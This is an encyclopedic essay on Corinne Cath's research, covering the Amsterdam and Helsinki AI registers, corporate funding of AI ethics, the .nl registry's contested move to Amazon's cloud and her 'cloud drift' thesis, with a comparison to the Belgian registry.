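In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to launch public registers of the AI they used. According to Floridi's *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, an entry describes what a system does and where, which data the city trained it on, how the city checked it for bias and other risks, and how people use it. Residents can also see who is responsible and send comments.

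Floridi welcomed the registers within a month of their launch. He thought AI could help cities with problems that would otherwise take human intelligence and perhaps more money than they could afford. He saw fear of AI as an obstacle, and thought the registers could reduce it by showing people ordinary uses of AI, so that they came to see it as another public utility. He granted that transparency has limits as a source of trust, but believed officials would act better simply because someone might be watching. Even if the registers failed, he wrote, they showed a good way to use AI in public services.

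Cath and Jansen disagreed in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), whose title refers to the consolation that things could be worse. Fieke Jansen was then a doctoral researcher at the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff. She and Cath had talked to people who worked for the city of Amsterdam and found them well aware of the register's limits.

They counted eight entries, three from Amsterdam and five from Helsinki. Amsterdam listed a system that checks parked cars, one that sorts complaints about public spaces by keyword, and one that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally renting out a home to tourists. Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system for the public libraries, according to SF Magazine's *Opening a Window on Government AI*.

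Neither city listed any system for policing or welfare, where Cath and Jansen saw the greatest danger of discrimination. Both also left out companies' systems. Amsterdam's register covered the city's own parking scanners but not the commercial scanning vehicles there. It also omitted police trials of facial recognition, which took place where the city itself was monitoring crowds. While Cath and Jansen were working on the article, Amsterdam removed two entries from the register. One described a system for checking whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Its page stayed online, but the homepage no longer linked to it, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why.

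Cath and Jansen doubted that the gaps in the registers would close. The Dutch government had told the public little about an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, which campaigners defeated in court. A government that disclosed so little was unlikely to list the system in a register voluntarily, and an Amsterdam register would not have helped people in other cities that tried the system. In 2021 the Dutch cabinet fell after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Floridi had written of a fear that the Terminator might be coming. Cath and Jansen replied that Dutch critics feared the state, and with good reason. They called praise for the registers "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that make people feel safe without making them much safer.

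Cath and Jansen have the stronger argument about the registers as they stood in 2021. Floridi could answer that the registers were new. Cities for Digital Rights' *AI as Public Service* reported that the cities expected to add all their algorithms, and an Amsterdam official promised the same. But even a complete city register would leave out algorithms used by the police and private companies.

However, their examples don't always support their argument. They describe the listed systems as largely uncontentious, yet the one for holiday rentals also scores people on how likely they are to be breaking the rules. Secrecy was central to the welfare case, and a compulsory register covering the national government would have addressed it directly. They accept registers as one part of a framework that also limits how public bodies and companies may use automated systems, but their conclusion that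 AI is "rarely the right means to deliver public services" goes much further. The failure of fraud detection is good evidence against using automated systems to flag suspects, but weak evidence against uses such as a library chatbot.

*Dutch Comfort* reverses Cath's earlier position on whether to use AI at all. In 2017 she and her co-authors took the spread of AI more or less for granted and asked how to steer it, and they reported the proposed register of robots without objecting to it. On corporate power, the article extends her earlier criticism. She and her 2017 co-authors had warned against treating AI as "merely another utility" that governments could wait to regulate, so on that point it was Floridi who changed his view. Some of the difference may also come from her choice of co-authors. The 2017 proposals drew on the digital ethics of Floridi's research group, whereas the introduction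 she wrote alone a year later is already closer to *Dutch Comfort*.

Cath and Jansen agreed with Floridi on one point, that debates about AI spent too much time on "pointless but very distracting speculations" about superintelligence and hostile robots. They said so in passing and gave no argument about how likely such dangers are.

### Who pays for AI ethics

In 2018, Cath asked who benefits from the agenda for AI governance. In 2022, she applied the same question to researchers, including herself. In *Your Thoughts for a Penny?*, she and Os Keyes describe their own dealings with technology companies. Keyes, then a doctoral candidate in the US and a former data scientist, had already written with Cath about voice assistants for trans and non-binary people. The chapter appeared in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection by Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) about the funding of AI ethics.

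They argue that as governments and independent funders pay for less university research, companies with an interest in the results pay for more. These companies can choose whom to support, and they tend to prefer scholars who want to improve AI systems over those who question the business behind them. This lets a company influence a whole field without telling anyone what to write.

Cath describes encountering this kind of influence herself. Some of the projects she joined concerned the ethics of using AI to moderate social media posts. She hoped to learn how the companies made decisions, and she found their staff unusually open. But when she suggested discussing the companies' reliance on collecting personal data, senior academics stopped her. They told her that the money came with "no strings attached" and that they could write what they liked, but they would not tell a company to give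 up its main source of profit.

Keyes had more freedom, because a Microsoft fellowship they won in 2019 paid their salary and tuition for three years and let them choose their own research. They wanted to get rid of facial recognition. When they testified to the Washington state legislature in favour of regulating it, Microsoft opposed them. The company argued, among other things, that it could fix the technology's biases itself with the help of diverse experts, and Keyes believed this meant people like them. The fellowship also brought Keyes new colleagues at Microsoft, which left less time for the communities that had motivated the research.

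The most serious objection to this argument is that almost any evidence can be made to fit it. If a company funds mild critics, it is narrowing the debate, and if it funds someone who wants to abolish one of its products, it is buying a good reputation. Both may be true, but it is hard to think of a grant that would count against the theory. Scholars who favour modest reforms may also seek out company money more often, in which case the money isn't changing their minds. The two stories can't settle this, partly because Cath and Keyes blended several experiences into each and left most of the people and companies unnamed. Comparing what researchers wrote before and after they took the money would be a better test. Still, Cath's account of senior academics ruling out a topic in advance is direct evidence of self-censorship, at least in the projects she saw.

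Cath and Keyes favor what the political theorist Bonnie Honig calls feminist refusal. In their version, researchers treat both accepting and refusing money as tactics, decide together with the people their choices affect, and keep reviewing the decision. A researcher might, for example, take a company's grant and make the limits of what the company is willing to change part of the study. Cath and Keyes don't recommend that everyone refuse the money, because a professor can turn down a grant more easily than a student can and universities have moral problems of their own. Taking the money and writing whatever one likes may work once or twice, but only until the funders talk to each other.

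This is realistic advice for researchers who need an income, but very permissive. Cath and Keyes give no example of a grant that a researcher should refuse, so someone who wanted the money could nearly always find a tactical reason to take it. Their advice to funders is more definite. They want governments and foundations to pay for critical work outside the usual universities and charities, and they point to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded with foundation money after Google pushed her out. At the end of the chapter, they disclose that Cath had no funding for it and that Keyes was still on the Microsoft fellowship.

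## Research on cloud computing and the return to ARTICLE 19

After her doctorate, Cath was vice president of research at the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that gives grants for open-source technology. According to TU Delft, she became an affiliate of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge in June 2022 and a fellow of the University of Amsterdam's critical infrastructure lab in January 2023. The lab's researchers study the politics of communication networks and data centres, including their environmental costs. Ten Oever, her first boss at ARTICLE 19, and Jansen, her co-author on the city registers, both work there.

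Cath was also a postdoctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, where she worked with Seda Gürses in AlgoSoc, a public-values research programme funded by the Dutch education ministry. She studied how dependence on cloud computing affects public institutions, such as those that administer justice.

By April 2025 she was back at ARTICLE 19 as head of its global digital team, much the same job ten Oever had once held. By mid-2026 she was the team's interim director, and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Dr Corinne Cath* page still listed her with that title in late November.

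### Power over infrastructure

An organisation that uses cloud computing rents processing power, storage and software in another company's data centres instead of running its own machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, often called hyperscalers, have about two thirds of the world market.

Before she wrote much about the cloud herself, Cath edited *Eaten by the Internet* (2023), a collection of fifteen short chapters. The title plays on the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that software was eating the world. In the introduction, she argues that whoever controls internet infrastructure controls the limits of public speech, and much of economic and political life. Shivan Kaul Sahib writes that only very large companies can provide some online privacy services, and only companies like Netflix or Google can afford to buy them, which makes privacy a luxury. Michael Veale argues that Google and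 Apple design privacy measures for online advertising in ways that hurt their competitors more than they help users. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, says in an interview that people with real power don't have to be public.

Cath's claim is too simple as a general rule. Other contributors describe governments that censor people through internet providers they don't own, so the owner of the equipment is not always in control. Her introduction allows for this by treating states as a second source of power that works through the companies.

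### The Dutch registry and Amazon

Her main case is SIDN, the foundation that has run the .nl domain for thirty years. It has about 100 staff and is a registry, meaning it keeps the authoritative list of names ending in .nl, of which there are just over six million. People buy a name from a registrar, often a hosting company, which enters it in SIDN's system.

The Dutch government told MPs in 2024, in answers published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, that this work involves both a registration system and the Domain Name System. The registration system records who holds each name, which company manages it and which servers hold the site's address. SIDN connects the two systems by using its registration records to generate a "zone file", which gives the Domain Name System a list of the existing .nl names and the servers for each.

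In January 2024 SIDN announced that it would move part of its operations to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Early press reports said the move covered its "complete ICT services", but SIDN told the government that only its registration system would move. SIDN had run that system itself since 2010 and considered it outdated, hard to maintain and a growing risk to continuity, as Computable's *Kabinet stelt beperking aan verhuizing SIDN-systeem naar AWS* (2025) reported.

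SIDN's *Backgrounds to our choice for public cloud and AWS* (2024) says the decision was difficult because the foundation valued digital autonomy. The deciding factor was "the need to assure the permanent availability of .nl and protect our data", and AWS met SIDN's requirements better than the other platforms it had considered. SIDN promised to use open-source software and open standards, and hoped to move to a Dutch or European provider later. Its *Why the AWS public cloud is our preferred option* adds that every .nl website and email address would keep working even if AWS failed worldwide. That is plausible because browsers don't consult the registration system, so an outage would mainly stop people from registering or changing names.

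The reaction was hostile. DutchNews' *Criticism as Dutch domain registry plans move to Amazon cloud* (2024) reported that MPs wanted the government to explain itself, since it officially favoured keeping .nl on Dutch or European servers. In a letter reproduced in Waag Futurelab's *Why moving .nl-domains to Amazon is a bad idea*, the Dutch branch of the Internet Society, an association that promotes an open internet, wrote that the decision undermined the country's digital sovereignty.

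Cath and the technologist Bert Hubert took a different view in *The Dangers of Moving Key Internet Governance Functions to Amazon's Cloud*, published in February 2024. They pointed to a few sentences in SIDN's press release about plans to sell registration software to other registries by subscription, together with CIRA, the registry for Canada's .ca. If these plans had influenced the choice, they wrote, AWS really was the better partner, because a worldwide service needs a worldwide cloud. SIDN denied that the plans had influenced it, saying the partnership with CIRA was "entirely separate" from the choice of AWS. Cath had thus taken a side in public two years before she published her main study of the case.

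### What SIDN decided

SIDN agreed to take no irreversible steps until the government had finished its investigations. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, analysed the risks, and SIDN changed its plan as a result. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *SIDN places zonefile database with Dutch cloud provider* (2025), SIDN would place the database behind the zone file with a Dutch company instead of AWS. The cabinet accepted this smaller move in January 2025. The consultancy KPMG had found that no Dutch or European cloud provider fully met SIDN's requirements at the time. SIDN and the economics ministry also agreed that SIDN should try to keep the whole technical chain behind .nl on Dutch soil and with a Dutch host, with strict conditions where this was impossible.

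In March 2025 parliament voted unanimously against the move. Cath's *Clouds Over Public Infrastructure* (2025) described the vote as a temporary halt. The halt did prove temporary, since SIDN's *Annual Report 2025* again says that part of the system will move to the public cloud. Computable's *Hoe SIDN ondanks politieke druk toch naar AWS gaat* (2026), an advertorial about SIDN's security chief, calls the outcome a refinement of the original plan.

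SIDN also says it wants to bring that part back to the Netherlands eventually, and it planned to continue talks with three cloud providers in 2026. Hello Registry, the replacement system SIDN is developing with CIRA, was due to take over .nl on 1 September 2026. SIDN postponed the switch to 3 November, according to Realtime Register's *SIDN Announces New Hello Registry Migration Date*.

### Cloud drift

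In *Cloud drift*, Cath (2026) examined the case through documents and 13 interviews. She starts from the idea that the bodies that run the internet owe their authority partly to operating its infrastructure themselves. "Cloud drift" is her term for the gradual change in such a body when it moves core operations to a hyperscaler. She argues that the change can begin while the body is still planning the move, and that it affects people, systems and purpose.

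An institution's staff changes when it moves to the cloud, because cloud skills replace knowledge of the institution's own work. Cath reported in 2025 that SIDN was already hiring AWS specialists over experts with broader skills, and that managing a supplier was replacing in-house technical work. In its summary of the 2026 article, ARTICLE 19's *Netherlands* describes veteran engineers who could "just pick up the phone" to colleagues at other networks when something went wrong, and who leave or lose influence as institutions adopt the cloud. Those calls relied on the same informal trust that Cath had seen engineers build over drinks at the IETF.

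In *Achtergronden bij onze keuze voor public cloud en AWS* (2024), however, SIDN says that it controls all the software on its own Domain Name System servers and must keep deep knowledge of that system. Its research department still runs its own equipment, which it moved to a Dutch research institute's data centre in 2025. Any loss of expertise may therefore be confined to the registration system. Staffing figures from before and after 2024 would help settle this.

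Control over systems passes to the cloud company because it owns the "production environment", where the live software runs. Amazon then decides the prices, the available computing power and which services to keep offering. SIDN's response is to write software that could run elsewhere. In SIDN's *We want to continue pioneering*, a staff member promised to use as few AWS-specific functions as possible. Keeping that promise would reduce the problem, but SIDN would also give up some of the conveniences that lead people to choose AWS.

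The evidence is strongest for the third change, in which a local public steward starts to behave like a software vendor. Since January 2026, a separate company, SIDN Business B.V., has been responsible for selling services based on Hello Registry. SIDN and CIRA have promoted the system to other registries with demonstrations and a stand at an industry meeting in Dublin. The Faroe Islands' registry, which has just over 10,000 names, chose the system in November 2026, according to Domain Brief's *Die Färöer verlegen .fo auf die Registry-Plattform von CIRA und SIDN* (2026).

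But this evidence doesn't show that the cloud caused the change. SIDN joined CIRA's platform in October 2023, three months before it announced the move to AWS. Cath herself wrote in an abstract for *Infrastructural Ruptures* (2025), a conference panel with Jansen, ten Oever and others, that SIDN's commercial ambitions guided its choice of AWS. If she is right, the change of purpose came first and helped cause the migration.

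She could reply that the two reinforced each other, and that preparing for a move counts as part of the drift. That is reasonable, but it makes the effects of the cloud hard to separate from those of whatever made managers want it. SIDN also had ordinary financial reasons to look for outside customers. The number of .nl names fell by more than 120,000 in both 2024 and 2025 while its costs rose. A registry in that position might start selling software even if it kept running all its own servers.

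### The Belgian comparison

Thirteen interviews at and around one registry can show how such a change might happen, but not how often it does. When the article came out in May 2026, SIDN had not yet moved .nl to the new system, so the evidence is mostly about preparation for the move. Cath writes that the pattern probably extends to universities, media organisations and governments, a hypothesis that other studies could test.

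Belgium is a useful test of drift, which should be further along there than at SIDN because the .be registry, DNS Belgium, has run its registration system on AWS since 2017. In December 2025 DNS Belgium announced that it would leave AWS. Its general manager, Philip Du Bois, said that AWS had "certainly benefited our services", but that the benefit no longer outweighed the risk of sudden American restrictions or tariffs. A year later the registry chose the French company Scaleway. It will move the small .brussels and .vlaanderen domains in the first half of 2027 and .be later, according to Tweakers' *Infrastructuur achter .be-domeinen draait in 2027 op Franse Scaleway-servers* (2026).

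DNS Belgium evidently kept enough expertise and independence to decide to leave after eight years. This counts against the strongest version of Cath's claim, that the damage can be permanent. ARTICLE 19 fairly cites the Belgian plan as proof that "cloud drift is not destiny".

Leaving AWS takes work, however. DNS Belgium (2026) first replaced its Oracle database with an open-source one, partly because Oracle's licences were less flexible on a European cloud. Domain Brief's *DNS Belgium verlegt die Registrierung von .be von AWS zu Scaleway* (2026) adds that the registry will keep using AWS for less critical work for now.

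DNS Belgium is also moving to another commercial cloud, Scaleway. Cath attributes the changes she describes to the commercial cloud model itself, wherever the servers are. On that view, the move solves the political problem but leaves much of the institutional one. Nobody seems to have studied whether the registry's staff and priorities changed after 2017.

### Would in-house systems be better?

SIDN had full control over its old system and still found the software hard to maintain, so running a system in-house doesn't guarantee that it is safe. A big cloud company can also spend far more on security than a registry with 100 staff. But a registry with its own machines doesn't depend on a company that the US government can give orders to, and the AIVD's analysis led SIDN to keep its most sensitive database off AWS.

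The cost is easier to estimate roughly. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, expects to spend about €5 million on reducing its own dependence on American cloud companies, according to Techzine's *European internet registry set to exit US hyperscalers*. Spread over six million .nl names, that would be a one-off cost of a little over 80 cents per name. SIDN charges registrars a basic price of €4.38 a year. The comparison is loose because RIPE NCC does different work, but it suggests that a registry of SIDN's size could afford more independence. That need not mean returning to in-house servers. RIPE NCC's director told members that going back to the systems it had before the cloud was not an option, because they now expect more security and resilience.

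### Why a Dutch cloud is not enough

Many of SIDN's critics wanted it to choose a Dutch company instead. Cath disagreed in her report *Clouds Over the Netherlands* (2025). The report discusses the American election of November 2024, so the 2023 date on her website can't be right, but the repository's date of 16 April 2025 fits.

She argues that a public body changes when it hands its operations to a business that profits from selling more computing, even if that business is Dutch or the service is AWS's "sovereign cloud". She quotes open letters in which staff at Dutch universities made a similar argument, warning that the cloud turns universities from sources of innovation into "consumers of services". She also doubts that local firms can match the hyperscalers' scale, and would rather ask whether society needs so much computing.

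Cath also objects to the language of sovereignty, which she considers nationalistic and militaristic. She praises a group of Dutch providers for building an alternative called Cloud Kootwijk, but criticises the name, which refers to Radio Kootwijk, a transmitter that linked the Netherlands with its colony in what is now Indonesia.

Her point about the business model is good, and the sovereignty debate largely missed it. But she gives too little weight to which country's law applies. DNS Belgium worried that the US government might restrict the service, and a European provider removes most of that danger even if it changes nothing else. Cath takes the danger seriously elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #270 Everything in the Cloud* (2025) records that at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, with a Microsoft lawyer on the panel, she asked whether a company's promise to resist government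 requests for data could outweigh American law.

Her alternative is also vague. She wants to change the economics of computing as a whole, which a registry cannot do. Her advice that SIDN go back to running .nl, which brings in a steady income, is more practical. With fewer domain names and higher costs, that income is less secure than she suggests, though SIDN did announce a stronger focus on .nl in 2025.

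### Newsrooms and European law

Cath and Agustin Ferrari Braun of the University of Amsterdam studied the same questions in journalism. For their handbook chapter *Clouded judgments* (Ferrari Braun and Cath, 2026), they interviewed workers and managers at a large media group and a small independent outlet in France and the Netherlands. Earlier research had mostly looked at how platforms distribute news, while they looked at the systems journalists use to produce it. They concluded that moving these systems to the cloud leaves news organisations dependent on the hyperscalers and changes how they organise their work.

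They say that the cloud "systematically diminishes media autonomy", which is a broad conclusion to draw from two organisations. The interviews are better suited to explaining why publishers accept their dependence on it. Ferrari Braun studied that question in *"Reliable and cheap"?* (2026), which he wrote alone, and found that managers justified using the cloud by describing it as dependable and inexpensive.

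At ARTICLE 19, Cath has also used her research to make demands of lawmakers. The European Commission planned to publish a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 to expand data centre capacity, support European cloud companies and steer public bodies towards them. In *EU*, written before the proposal was due, ARTICLE 19 objected that Europe has enough data centres but lacks software that can compete with the hyperscalers' databases and identity systems, which customers find very hard to leave. Without human rights safeguards, Cath said, more capacity "simply provides more facilities for current incumbents to control and coerce European politics".

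ARTICLE 19 cites research for its claim about capacity, but its first recommendation, sensibly, is for the Commission to check how much of the existing capacity is in use, which suggests that the organisation isn't certain either. It also recommends funding open-source cloud services and creating a public marketplace for basic computing, which are more concrete than anything Cath had proposed to the Dutch. Another recommendation, which turns the idea of cloud drift into a rule, would require public institutions to assess a cloud contract against their mission before they move. This would not have stopped SIDN, but it might have forced a discussion about Hello Registry before the decision instead of after it.

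### Back at the human rights group

In 2026 Cath spoke about this to HRPC, the group whose documents she had helped to write, at the IETF's meeting in Vienna. In *The Internet's Resilience and the Cloud*, she told the engineers that the cloud is changing both the internet's structure and the bodies that run it. Traffic used to pass up through a hierarchy of networks and down again. Many smaller networks now connect directly to the big cloud companies, which she fears are becoming choke points. She asked whether the cloud was undoing principles the engineers care about, such as having no single point of control and letting each network run itself.

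This was a shrewder pitch than the one the advocates had made ten years earlier, because it appealed to the engineers' own values and not to the Universal Declaration. But it also conflates two separate problems, since a registry that rents servers for its records doesn't change how data travels. The old hierarchy also had a centre, the few dozen large networks at the top that direct connections now bypass. Her argument about choke points therefore needs evidence that the cloud companies have more power over traffic than those networks had.
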